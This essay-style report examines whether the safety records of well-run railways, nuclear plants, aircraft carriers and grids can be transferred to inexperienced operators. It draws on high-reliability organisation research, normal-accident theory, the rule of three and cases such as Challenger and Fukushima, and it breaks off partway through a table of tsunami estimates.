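# Whether the reliability of well-run national infrastructure can be transferred to less experienced operators

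## The argument for transfer and what a good safety record can show

Some countries have run nuclear reactors, airlines, railways or power grids for decades with almost no serious accidents. Their companies sell the same technology abroad, often to countries or organisations that have never run it before. These buyers get the same level of safety if it comes from the technology itself, but they may get much less if it depends on the people who run the technology and the authorities who oversee them.

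Japan's sale of its high-speed railway to India is a current case. The Shinkansen, or bullet train, began running in October 1964. Over the next sixty years, no derailment or collision on the full-standard network killed a passenger, according to *Safety and Convenience*, an anniversary history on Nippon.com. The oldest line, the Tokaido, has carried about 7.2 billion passengers, according to JR Central (2025), which runs it. India has one of the world's longest rail networks but has never operated a line of this kind. The Straits Times (2026), in an article about the delayed bullet-train project, calls the safety record of the country's existing railways "once-woeful". The same article puts the cost of the new 508 km line from Mumbai to Ahmedabad at US$17 billion, with a Japanese loan covering 81 per cent. A first stretch of about 100 km should open in 2027, and trains will eventually run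 at 320 km/h.

Sellers sometimes state the case for transfer outright. Northeast Maglev's *Safe transportation*, a page from a company that wants to build a Japanese magnetic-levitation line in the United States, promises that the trains will bring Japan's safety culture with them. A promoter has an interest in saying so, and the promise leaves out most of the steps. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

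1. The system has been reliable at home.
2. Somebody knows what made it reliable.
3. The seller can carry those causes to the new operator.
4. The causes will last once they are there.

A clean record is direct evidence for the first premise only, and Japan's is very good evidence for it. It is harder to know what caused the record. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that researchers who pick organisations for their good records have looked only at successes. They cannot tell whether the practices they find produced the success, or whether the same practices would work elsewhere. For example, US air traffic control was a favourite subject of the Berkeley researchers who studied unusually reliable organisations. In the view of Leveson and her colleagues, it is safe largely because its designers made it tolerate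 mistakes. They divided the airspace into separate sectors, limited the points at which one sector affects the next, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct an error. An operator that copied the controllers' habits without the spacing would therefore lack much of what makes the system safe.

The causes would have to last for a very long time. World Nuclear News (2026) reports in *Bangladesh's Rooppur 1 supplies country's first nuclear energy* that the two Russian-designed reactors at Rooppur have a life of 60 years, which could be extended by 20, so most of the people who will run them at the end have not been born.

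### Reliability, safety and related terms

*Reliability* is the probability that a system performs its intended function over a stated time or number of uses. *Safety* is freedom from unacceptable harm. A system can easily have one without the other. Leveson and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while poisoning the neighbours. A plant that is never built is safe but produces nothing. Accidents can also happen when every part works. The Mars Polar Lander spacecraft was lost because its landing legs produced a signal as they unfolded, which the software read as touchdown, so it shut off the engines too early. The legs, software and engines had all met their specifications, but the designers had overlooked how they would interact.

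The distinction between safety and reliability matters in practice for a new operator, because it can often make its service safer by accepting less reliability. If a new railway stops its trains in every heavy storm, they will be late but safe. Conversely, a punctual first year is weak evidence that the line is safe. In the four premises, "reliable" has to mean both that the trains run and that they run without killing anyone.

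A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a train travelling at 320 km/h or a reactor core containing hot fuel. *Risk* combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the plant, airline, line or grid and is responsible for its safety day to day. The *regulator* is the public body that licenses and inspects operators and can compel them to act.

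*Safety culture* means the shared attitudes and habits that decide how much weight an organisation gives to safety. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident and tried to define it precisely in *Safety Culture* (1991). The definition makes safety "an overriding priority" and covers both the attitudes of individuals and the way an organisation works. The group foresaw that the definition would be difficult to apply because nearly everyone who reads a description of a good safety culture will say they already work that way.

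### Four things that can be carried

A seller can try to transfer equipment, procedures, people and institutions to a new operator. These get harder to transfer in roughly that order.

Equipment can be exported, but not always as a complete system. MLIT, Japan's transport ministry, credits the Shinkansen's record to vehicles, signals and operating systems working together, and *Safety and Convenience* ranks automatic train control as the most important of the safety systems. India is reportedly replacing that system on its bullet train line. In *'Shinkansen Trains & Our Signalling Are Inseparable'*, Kharade (2026) reports a complaint by Hideki Makihara, a Japanese engineer who once worked on the project, that an Indian tender of January 2025 specified a European signalling standard for the whole line. This is one man's account, and officials had not replied to it when the article appeared.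 The same day, India's foreign ministry dismissed a former Japanese minister's criticism of the project's delays and said the two countries were still working closely together, according to Business Today's *India dismisses ex Japanese minister's criticism on bullet train delay* (2026). European signalling need not be any less safe, but Japan achieved its record with a particular combination of trains, signals and operating rules, and if Makihara is right, the Indian line will use a different one.

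A seller can translate its procedures, including rulebooks, maintenance schedules, checklists and emergency drills, and hand them over in a week, but this does not determine how the buyer's staff will use them. The IAEA group held that good practices are not enough "if applied mechanically". It also called for alertness, judgement and a sense of accountability, which manuals do not supply.

A seller can pass on some of its expertise by training the buyer's staff or lending its own. Bangladesh's operating company plans a ten-month trial period at Rooppur with Russia before regular commercial supply begins. India's government hopes to use the skills from its first high-speed line to build others. Experienced people have knowledge that nobody has written down, and an operator can lose it when they resign, retire or go home.

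Institutions are the laws, regulators, courts and accident investigators that surround an operator. The IAEA group placed national legislation at the top of everything that affects a plant's safety, and wanted regulators to have enough staff, money and legal power, and freedom from undue interference. An exporter cannot ship these with the equipment. Russia designed the reactors at Rooppur, but Bangladesh's own regulator issued the site licence in 2016 and the operating licence in April 2026. A buyer has to build its own regulator or rely on the judgement of someone else's. When a promoter offers to deliver a safety culture along with the trains, the offer depends far more on people and institutions than on the equipment.

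### What a record without accidents proves

Suppose an operator has got through *n* trials (flights, surgical operations, train runs) without the accident in question. If the chance of an accident on each trial is *p*, and the trials are independent, then the chance of a clean run that long is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 95% convention, the highest accident rate still compatible with the record is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

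$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to fellow surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. They give it for *n* above 30. The same bound works for accidents per year, even over a short record, provided accidents arrive at a constant rate.

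The result is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, warns that quoting 3/*n* as the frequency of a side effect nobody has seen can make it look more common than it is.

With enough accident-free trials, the upper limit on the accident rate becomes very low. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, two of the Berkeley researchers, reported in 1991 that US air traffic controllers had handled aircraft more than 75 million times a year for five years without a collision between aircraft they were following and directing by radar ("positive radar control"). That makes *n* about 375 million, and 3/*n* about 8 collisions per billion handlings. We can accept from this record alone, without a theory of air traffic control, that it was safe in those years.

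The Tokaido line also has a strong safety record, though not as strong as its passenger count suggests. One derailment would endanger hundreds of passengers together, so the line's 7.2 billion passengers can't be counted as independent trials. If we assume an average of 700 passengers per run, to get the order of magnitude, the record covers about 10 million runs, and the ceiling is 3 fatal accidents per 10 million runs.

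If a newcomer has run four reactors for five years each without an accident, it has 20 accident-free reactor-years. The ceiling on its accident rate is then 3/20, or 0.15 accidents per reactor per year, which would mean one accident every six or seven years at each reactor. The United Arab Emirates is close to this example. According to the IAEA's *United Arab Emirates* reactor list, the country's four Barakah reactors joined the grid between August 2020 and March 2024, which adds up to about 18 reactor-years by early December 2026.

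Engineers think modern reactors are far safer than that, but their reasons don't come from the operating record. Designers work to targets for the frequency of *core damage*, an accident in which the fuel overheats and breaks down. Slides from Bern University of Applied Sciences list a 1982 US target of one in 10,000 per year. The newcomer's ceiling is 1,500 times higher. Bringing it down to the target by experience alone would take 30,000 clean reactor-years, or 7,500 years for four reactors.

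Another way to see how little the 20 years prove is to ask how often operators of very different quality would get through them unharmed:

| True rate of core damage per reactor-year | Chance of 20 clean reactor-years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 82% |
| 1 in 10 | 14% |

The record makes the worst operator in the table less likely but barely distinguishes between the others. Someone who initially considered "1 in 10,000" and "1 in 100" equally likely would end up at odds of only about 55 to 45 in favor of the safer figure, even though the two differ a hundredfold in danger.

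The same design may have run elsewhere for a long time, and adding those years to the newcomer's is sensible for some purposes. A pump of a given make, with similar maintenance, probably fails about as often in one country as in another. But the rule of three applies only if all the trials carry the same risk. Counting Japanese train runs as evidence about Indian ones therefore assumes that the change of operator makes no difference, which is what advocates of transfer need to show.

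The value of a safety record also depends on what people counted and how thoroughly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thorough the search was, and how many cases it covered for how long. Train collisions are easy to detect. Near-misses and minor faults happen often enough to give a new operator a usable sample within a year or two, but a low count may mean either that the operator is careful or that its workers don't report them.

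At the start, a newcomer's safety can be judged only from indirect evidence: analysis of the design, staff training, inspection findings, minor failures, the strength of the regulator, and the experience of countries in a similar position. Bangladesh's regulator licensed Rooppur 1 seven months before the reactor first supplied the grid on 17 November 2026, in a test that the operating company expected to last eight to ten hours.

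### Two standards of comparison

How much evidence is enough depends on what the new operator is compared with. Sales material usually implies that the system will be as safe as it is in its home country. A government deciding whether to buy may reasonably care more about whether the system will be safer than whatever its own country would otherwise use.

The answers can differ. According to The Straits Times, a journey between Mumbai and Ahmedabad now takes about six hours by rail, or four to five by air including time at airports. The new line should cut it to just under two. If the line turned out several times as dangerous as the Tokaido, it would fail the first standard but could still save lives by drawing passengers from older and more dangerous trains. If most of its passengers would otherwise have flown, it might save none, since scheduled flying is generally very safe, though its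 safety varies a good deal between countries.

It is also easier to test whether the new line is safer than the older trains than whether it matches the Tokaido. If the older trains had one fatal accident per million runs (an invented figure), three million runs without one on the new line would be enough to conclude that it was safer. Matching the upper limit on the Tokaido's accident rate would take ten million.

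The weaker standard has its own problems. An average can hide the size of the worst case. Coal does its damage steadily, but a reactor accident can do it all at once, including to people across a border who never got any of the electricity. Those neighbours have good reason to insist on the stricter comparison. The buyer also chooses the alternative, and may be tempted to pick the worst option already in use and ignore the best one the same money could buy. If the lender allowed it, US$17 billion would pay for a great deal of new track and signalling on India's ordinary railways, which carried 7.41 billion passengers in 2025.

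## What studies of high-reliability organisations found

In the mid-1980s a group of researchers in California began studying how some organisations run dangerous technology at full capacity and almost never have a serious accident. They called these *high-reliability organisations* (HROs). The group's core members were the political scientist Todd La Porte, the organisation theorist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin, all at Berkeley, and Paul Schulman of nearby Mills College. A seller who wants a buyer to match its good record has to know what produced that record, and these studies are the best-known attempt to find out.

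### What the Berkeley group saw

The group started with three organisations that, as far as its members knew, kept meeting or beating very demanding standards. According to Bourrier's *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (2011), these were the US air traffic control system, the grid and power operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and peacetime flying from two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, USS *Enterprise* and USS *Carl Vinson*. The group later added the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. A longer version of the essay, *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011), reports that three senior researchers joined the carriers at sea for five to ten days at a time over three years. They watched from different parts of the ship and learned some of the jobs. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*,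 recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little value, because researchers have to know the basics of a place before they can ask sensible questions.

Air traffic control and the power grid depend on long training, careful selection and stable teams. The reliability of aircraft carriers was more puzzling. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) found that half of a carrier's officers leave each year and nearly the whole crew turns over in about forty months. Most of the sailors are young, and many are new to aircraft.

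The carrier crews still made very few serious mistakes. An aircraft lands on a carrier by catching a hook on a cable stretched across the deck. Separate teams below deck set four braking engines by hand for the weight and speed of each aircraft. A setting too heavy can tear out the hook, and one too light can let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck into the sea. In April 1987 the *Enterprise* reached its 250,000th such landing, or about a million engine settings, and its records showed no aircraft lost because of a wrong setting.

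Experienced deck supervisors recalled six or seven serious errors across the whole US fleet in twenty years, from which the researchers estimated a rate of about one per million settings. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 such errors per million. The estimated rate is excellent, but it covers only one task and relies on memory. Sailors also did not have to report a wrong setting that somebody corrected in time, so nobody can tell how often the cross-checks saved an aircraft.

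### How authority moves

La Porte and Consolini's 1991 article described organisations that switch between three ways of deciding things, depending on how fast events are moving.

In routine work, authority follows rank. Superiors give orders, subordinates follow standard procedures, and disagreements go up the chain of command.

When the tempo rises, decisions move to whoever has the relevant skill and the best view. Rochlin and colleagues found that events on the flight deck moved too fast for the salutes and formal orders they had expected. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking anyone. Superiors may criticise the decision afterwards, but they do not punish sailors for being wrong and often praise them publicly for being right. Roberts describes how senior people monitor the decisions of those below them and intervene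 only when they see something about to go wrong.

In an emergency, such as a fire on deck, people stop deferring to either rank or expertise and take up roles they have rehearsed for that kind of event, because there is no time to work out who knows most. Once the danger has passed, they go back to following rank.

An operator could write all this into a one-page handbook, but giving a sailor the right to stop flight operations is safe only because stopping is safe. Leveson and colleagues point out that the lowest ranks can decide only to abort a landing, and that the aircraft then climbs into nearly empty sky. A pilot who aborts a landing at a busy airport may meet another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and there have been near misses of this kind. Operators of other technologies would have to check whether stopping is safe for them. A train can usually stop where it is, but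 a reactor core needs cooling long after the chain reaction has ended.

### The five principles

Karl Weick, a psychologist who joined the Berkeley group early on, and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed the findings into five principles. They are now the usual summary of what an HRO does. Each of them has a counterpart in what Rochlin and colleagues saw on the carriers:

| Principle | Meaning | Example from the carriers |
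|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat small errors as warnings of larger ones | The Navy's flight manuals amount to a history of past errors, and forbid actions that have ended badly before |
| Reluctance to simplify | Distrust tidy explanations and familiar routines | Newly arrived officers question standard procedures, and long-serving petty officers argue back |
| Sensitivity to operations | Keep a close watch on what is happening now | As many as a dozen people around the ship follow the braking-engine settings over the communication nets |
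| Commitment to resilience | Prepare to contain trouble that prevention has missed | Most officers can do several jobs besides their own, and could take them over in an emergency |
| Deference to expertise | Let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank | Officers new to a job have to learn its details from senior enlisted specialists |

The principles are sensible but hard to use as instructions, because they mostly concern what people pay attention to and don't specify how many people should watch a landing or which small errors matter. Rochlin and colleagues noticed that the constant talk on the communication nets sounded incoherent to an outsider. Experienced sailors paid little attention to the words and listened for anything that did not fit the usual pattern, reacting to it almost at once. A new operator's staff can be just as preoccupied with failure and still miss an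 unusual signal, because they have not yet learned how the plant sounds when it is running normally.

### Conditions outside the organisation

La Porte and Consolini also noted that these organisations faced strong public pressure to work without failure and had relatively abundant resources, two conditions that an operator does not control. These conditions get much less attention than the five principles, although the group originally built them into the definition. Roberts reproduces Rochlin's 1993 criteria, which say that an HRO has to be very safe to be allowed to continue, that it also has to deliver a high level of service, and that outsiders notice and criticise any decline in either almost immediately. Bourrier complains that scholars and experts have since forgotten this half of the model and kept only the list of admirable habits.

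Public pressure works only if outsiders can find out what is going on and penalise the operator for failures. Americans hear about a mid-air collision within minutes, and the airlines, Congress and the press all have reasons to pursue it. An operator that belongs to the same ministry as its regulator, keeps its incident reports secret and has no competitors faces much weaker pressure, even if its staff have had the same training.

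Money matters because most of the safe practices look like waste. The Navy provides backup partly by running units below capacity, so that they can take over the work of a unit that fails. A utility with daily power cuts will find it hard to leave capacity idle. The researchers also followed a carrier whose commanders had shortened its *workup*, the period of practice at sea before a deployment, by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. They got through it, but the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher.

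A carrier replaces nearly everyone aboard in forty months and stays safe, but this doesn't show that inexperienced people can learn quickly without experienced colleagues. New arrivals join a crew that already knows the work, and the rest of the fleet keeps supplying experienced people. Rochlin and colleagues traced the continuity to chief petty officers, who spend long careers in one specialty and circulate among similar ships, to officers who have already served on other carriers, and to gradual rotation. A country's first reactor or high-speed line has no sister plants or lines to supply experienced staff.

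One member of the group saw the effects of lacking that continuity when visiting a brand-new American carrier. Its first crew could not arrange aircraft on the deck effectively, partly because someone had installed the planning model of the deck at right angles to the deck itself. The ship belonged to an established class, and its navy had more carrier experience than any other. The researchers expected the Soviet Navy, which was then fitting out its first large carrier, to need several workups of two or three years each before it approached Western rates of flying. They also expected deaths along the way unless the Soviets were "remarkably lucky". The Soviet Union broke up soon after the ship entered service, so the forecast was never fairly tested. It still shows that researchers who knew the carriers well thought a newcomer would have to learn most of the job for itself.

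### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow reached a much gloomier view of dangerous technology just before the Berkeley group began. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but a control-room light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling it needed.

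Perrow argued that two properties together make accidents inevitable in some systems. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines the first, *interactive complexity*, as the potential for parts to affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or understand at the time. The second, *tight coupling*, means that parts depend on each other so closely that a change in one quickly alters the others. Operators confused by a complex system would still have time to think if it were not tightly coupled, and engineers could predict the path of fast-moving events in a tightly coupled system if it were not complex. When a system has both properties, small failures combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow called this a *normal accident* because it results from the way the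 system is built and does not require an unusually careless operator.

He also thought that such systems put contradictory demands on management. Because they are complex, people on the spot need the freedom to investigate and improvise, but because they are tightly coupled, the same people need to follow a central plan immediately, as drilled. The shifting authority that La Porte and Consolini described in effect answers this, since the organisations they studied used both arrangements at different times.

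Perrow argued that every backup added to prevent accidents also makes the system more complex and may encourage people to take more risks. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that societies should not build systems of this kind if an accident would be catastrophic. If he was right, a new operator could copy the best operator perfectly and still eventually have an accident.

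The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two bodies of work against each other. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examined American nuclear weapons, a system with an apparently superb record, and found a long series of near-disasters in the archives. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin someone had wired it wrongly, so it signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer had to drive onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. The safety device had created the danger even though the guard and the pilots had followed their orders.

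Sagan called Perrow's theory pessimistic and the HRO work optimistic, and thought his own evidence favoured Perrow. La Porte replied in 1994 that the two approaches did not compete and that his Berkeley group had followed up Perrow's work by looking at organisations with fewer accidents than the theory predicted. Perrow rejected this and suspected the Berkeley researchers of getting too close to the people they studied to judge them objectively.

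Neither side has clearly won the dispute, mainly because the same facts can support both. Leveson and colleagues observe that the near-misses Sagan described could show either that the United States was lucky or that its defences worked. They also object to how Perrow classified industries. He placed aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex and tightly coupled systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining, which has always been dangerous, ranks fairly low on his chart. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred an industry's complexity partly from how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

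Researchers also disagree about which accidents count as normal accidents. Rochlin and colleagues wrote in 1987 that the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl met Perrow's criteria. Perrow left both off his list, and the sociologist Andrew Hopkins later argued that even Three Mile Island was not a normal accident. A buyer therefore cannot use the theory to estimate how often to expect one. Despite the criticism, the theory supports a narrower but useful claim that engineers make a system harder for any operator to run safely when they add hidden interactions and remove the time to respond.

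### Weaknesses of the evidence

Leveson and colleagues object that the HRO studies cover only successes. Roberts concedes that most research in the field still starts by picking organisations that seem reliable. Bourrier explains that the group never meant to take a large sample or to test whether a given organisation was an HRO, which it had decided before the fieldwork began.

Roberts tells an old army story that illustrates the danger of copying a successful organisation. An officer inspecting a gun crew noticed that one man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched each time the gun fired. Nobody could explain it until a First World War veteran said that the man was holding the horses, which the crew no longer had. Roberts thinks the organisations her group studied probably had obsolete drills too, but the researchers did not know the history well enough to spot them. Someone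 who faithfully copied an aircraft carrier's practices would also copy any obsolete drills among them.

The most informative evidence in the carrier study comes from its few contrasts, such as the shortened workup and the ship with a new crew. In both cases the type of ship and the navy stayed the same, but operations got worse when practice or experience was missing. These are single observations, but they are more direct evidence of cause than repeated visits to a ship that is running well. Bourrier's own fieldwork also compared four nuclear plants. Staff often departed from the written procedures at some plants and seldom at others, and she traced the difference to how each plant had organised the work.

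The Berkeley group did not intend its findings as instructions for other organisations. "Making things work better was not the reason for our being there," Rochlin wrote in 1996. The members thought that managers and regulators might take up their ideas if they wished, but they did not recommend that a hospital or a foreign utility do so. Many organisations have since tried to adopt HRO practices, but the group's observations do not show whether that works.

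The definition of a high-reliability organisation is loose. Roberts once proposed that an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues object that one can imagine a dangerous activity failing at any second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so an organisation could have a fatal accident every day and still qualify. They want researchers to compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period, and say that on this measure landing on an aircraft carrier is fairly dangerous. They give no figures, so the claim is hard to check.

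### Were the cases really so difficult?

A more serious objection is that the original cases were easier to make safe than the group believed. Leveson and colleagues had already argued this for air traffic control, with its separate sectors and wide spacing. They extend the argument to aircraft carriers, which in peacetime can delay or divert planes when something looks wrong. If these systems are loosely coupled, their good records do not contradict Perrow's theory.

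Leveson and colleagues rely heavily on La Porte and Consolini's own description, in which HRO staff know "almost everything technical about what they are doing" and work with stable, well-understood processes. Most organisations with dangerous technology do not have these advantages. According to Dulac and colleagues, the US space shuttle was flying at any one time with over 3,000 waivers for problems that engineers had not fully resolved. This fits the Berkeley group's view, since it never counted NASA, the shuttle's operator, as an HRO.

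In the carrier study, Rochlin and colleagues wrote that nobody on or off the ship could know every task needed to fly the aircraft safely, and that crews had learned to handle jets, angled decks and new landing systems on the job, with no books to guide them. Leveson and colleagues see only a handful of such changes in 75 years. These descriptions can both be right, because the engineering of each device was well understood and changed slowly, while the coordination of thousands of people around it was complicated and largely unwritten. An exporter of a mature design can hand over the engineering knowledge but is less likely to pass on the knowledge of how to coordinate the work.

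The cases were also unusual in that safety seldom conflicted with the mission. Air traffic control exists largely to keep aircraft apart, and a carrier on a training exercise loses little by cancelling a flight in bad weather. Safety does conflict with the mission at a power company that loses money every hour its reactor stands idle. Before the *Columbia* accident of 2003, NASA managers had said that safety came first, but Leveson and colleagues mention that the agency gave shuttle staff screensavers that counted down the seconds to the space station's completion date.

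Leveson and her co-authors accept some of the group's findings. They think aircraft carriers have a very strong safety culture and that other organisations should copy many aspects of it. But they argue that habits that are sufficient in a simple, forgiving system will not make a complicated, unforgiving one safe.

### An electricity grid under stress

Later studies tested the ideas on systems with less favourable conditions than the first cases. *High Reliability Management* (2008), by Emery Roe and Paul Schulman, describes the control room of the California Independent System Operator, which took over running most of the state's high-voltage grid in 1998. The operator had to balance supply and demand continuously, using power stations and lines owned by other companies. During the electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001, supplies ran short and prices rose sharply.

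Roe and Schulman found that the controllers changed how they worked depending on how unpredictably the system was moving and how many options they had for rebalancing it. On a calm day with plenty of options, they kept reserves ready "just in case". When conditions became volatile, they assembled each response "just in time". When the options ran out as well, they patched the system "just for now", knowing that each fix might cause the next problem. This was the most dangerous state. They could escape it by declaring an emergency and forcing demand down, which left everyone working "just this way".

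The grid had rolling blackouts in 2001 but did not collapse, even though the controllers often worked in conditions that no engineer had analysed beforehand. This weakens the claim that a high-reliability organisation needs stable technology and nearly complete knowledge. It makes experience look even more important, because the controllers got through by recognising patterns and imagining what might happen next. A grid also allows a kind of recovery that a reactor does not, because controllers can cut off one district to save the rest. Roberts, summarising a later chapter by Schulman and Roe, separates events that must never happen, such as a release of radiation, from those that are bound to happen, such as a power cut, where the aim is to recover quickly.

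### India's nuclear programme

India is the most direct test of transfer, because its heavy-water reactors descend from a Canadian design and its own Department of Atomic Energy has run them for decades. *Safety First?* (Ramana and Kumar, 2010) compared the department against the traits that researchers had found at well-run nuclear plants around the world. At those plants, employees can point out problems without fear, backups keep failures from escalating, and nobody believes the present level of safety is enough.

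The evidence on openness is strong. On an American aircraft carrier, a sailor who stops flight operations for a good reason can expect congratulations. Managers at a reprocessing plant in Kalpakkam responded differently to safety concerns after an accident in January 2003. A valve failed, and highly radioactive waste flowed into an area where employees were collecting a sample of much weaker waste. The plant was five years old, but that area had no radiation monitors and nothing to detect a failed valve. Six workers received high doses. A safety committee recommended a shutdown, but management kept the plant running. The employees' association sent the director ten demands, including a full-time safety officer, and got no reply. When the union went on strike some months later, management transferred some of its key members. The public learned of the accident only after the union leaked it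 to the press, and management then blamed the workers' "over enthusiasm and error of judgment".

The backups had failed at Narora ten years earlier. In March 1993 two turbine blades broke from fatigue, and the vibration ruptured pipes carrying hydrogen, which caught fire. The fire spread through the turbine building and damaged four sets of power cables, including the supply to the secondary cooling systems, and the whole plant lost electricity. Smoke drove the staff out of the control room after about ten minutes, but the operators had done their part by shutting the reactor down by hand. Four sets of cables offer little protection if one fire can reach them all, which is the weakness in redundancy that Perrow had described.

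Ramana and Kumar concluded that the department did not yet have the capacity to manage its nuclear facilities safely. *Nuclear power and public safety*, their separate article for a general audience, advised developing countries to treat the risk of a catastrophic accident as a major disadvantage of nuclear power.

They collected failures, so their method has the opposite bias to Berkeley's. Almost any country's nuclear industry would look bad in a list of its worst incidents, and they do not compare India's rate of incidents with any other country's. Some of the evidence comes from newspapers and unions, partly because outsiders cannot see the department's health records. They show that an operator with a mature foreign design and decades of practice can lack the habits that the HRO researchers thought essential and still have had no catastrophic release of radiation. Their evidence does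 not establish that Indian reactors were more dangerous than others. The Indian operator may have been safe for other reasons or simply lucky, and its record does not show which.

### Herders as reliability experts

Every organisation discussed so far had a capable state behind it or was part of one. Roe has also applied the idea to livestock herders in the drylands of Africa and elsewhere, who often have little help from any government. In *High reliability pastoralism* (1998), Roe, Lynn Huntsinger and Keith Labnow argued that outsiders wrongly see these herders as simply avoiding risk. Rain and grazing vary widely from place to place and year to year. The herders respond by varying what they do, for instance by moving or splitting their herds and keeping several kinds of animal, which gives them a fairly steady supply of milk, meat and income.

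If this is right, people can manage a difficult system reliably without wealth, written procedures or a strong regulator. But the comparison has limits. Herders can lose some animals in a bad year and learn from it, whereas an HRO in Rochlin's sense avoids learning by trial and error for fear that the first error will leave no chance to try again. The herders also grew up among relatives who had done the work all their lives, and a country buying its first reactor lacks that kind of experience.

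## How well-run systems lose their reliability

The argument for transfer starts from the premise that the system has been reliable at home. But a good record describes past years, and the operator may have changed since. In October 2010, Vietnam chose Japan to build its second nuclear plant. Two years earlier, the US nuclear regulator had called Japanese methods of assessing tsunami hazards "some of the most advanced in the world" (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015, *The Fukushima accident was preventable*). Less than five months after Vietnam's decision, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three of its reactors melted down.

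Decline is hard to see because dangerous systems have several layers of protection. Suppose a plant gets into a dangerous situation 100 times a year, and three independent checks stand between each one and an accident. If each check misses one case in a hundred, all three fail together once in a million cases, or once in 10,000 years. If each gets worse until it misses one case in ten, the plant can expect an accident every ten years. Accidents are then a thousand times more likely, yet each check still works nine times out of ten and the plant may run for a decade without harm. These figures are invented, and they make real plants look safer than they are, because one budget cut can weaken all three checks together.

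### Normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described one way that well-run systems lose their reliability. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. Two rubber rings sealed the joint, and the designers had not expected the gas to damage them at all. Engineers first found such damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981.

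Vaughan traced a repeating sequence in which engineers noticed damage, formally recorded it as a risk, studied it, concluded that the joint still had enough margin, and approved the next flight. When the shuttle came back safely, they came to expect that damage and judged the next, slightly worse case against it. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. She found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although she had expected to find them breaking rules to keep to the schedule.

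Before *Challenger*'s last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, that record is compatible with a loss rate as high as 12 per cent per flight, so the safe returns were weak evidence that the joint was sound. But they still shifted the burden of proof. When engineers at the rocket's manufacturer objected the night before the launch that the cold might stiffen the rings, managers in effect asked them to prove that flying was unsafe.

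The idea is easy to misuse because every large organisation tolerates small departures from its plans. Most are harmless, but after an accident any of them can look like an ignored warning. Vaughan's account is persuasive because the original expectation was on record and the engineers' own paperwork shows them moving away from it. A new operator that receives a rulebook without the reasons for its limits will find it harder to tell which departures matter.

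### Regulatory capture

A regulator should notice problems that the operator's staff have grown used to, but it may not if it has come to serve the industry it oversees, which is known as *regulatory capture*. The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in 1971. A company has far more at stake in how it is regulated than any one member of the public does, so it puts far more effort into influencing the rules.

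An industry can capture its regulator without bribes. Most of the experts may work for the companies, officials may hope for a job there later, and the regulator's own ministry may want the industry to grow. Capture is difficult to prove, because a regulator that agrees with a company may simply think the company is right. The evidence is stronger when a regulator leaves a company's safety calculations unchecked or lets the industry write the case against a new rule, and Japan's nuclear regulator did both.

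### What was known at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built Fukushima Daiichi on a bluff about 30 metres above the sea. It cut the site down to 10 metres, partly to make it easier to bring in equipment and pump up seawater for cooling. Estimates of the largest tsunami the plant might face then changed several times, according to Acton and Hibbs (2012), in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*:

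| Date of estimate | Height above sea level | Basis | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original licence | 3.1 m | A wave that reached the area from Chile in 1960 | TEPCO put the seawater pumps at 4 m and the main buildings at 10 m |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | A new method from Japan's society of civil engineers | TEPCO adopted the figure, but the regulator neither reviewed it nor updated the licence |
| 2008 | Over 15 m, after running up the slope | Trial simulations of a larger earthquake | TEPCO doubted the result, planned further study and told the regulator on 7 March 2011 |

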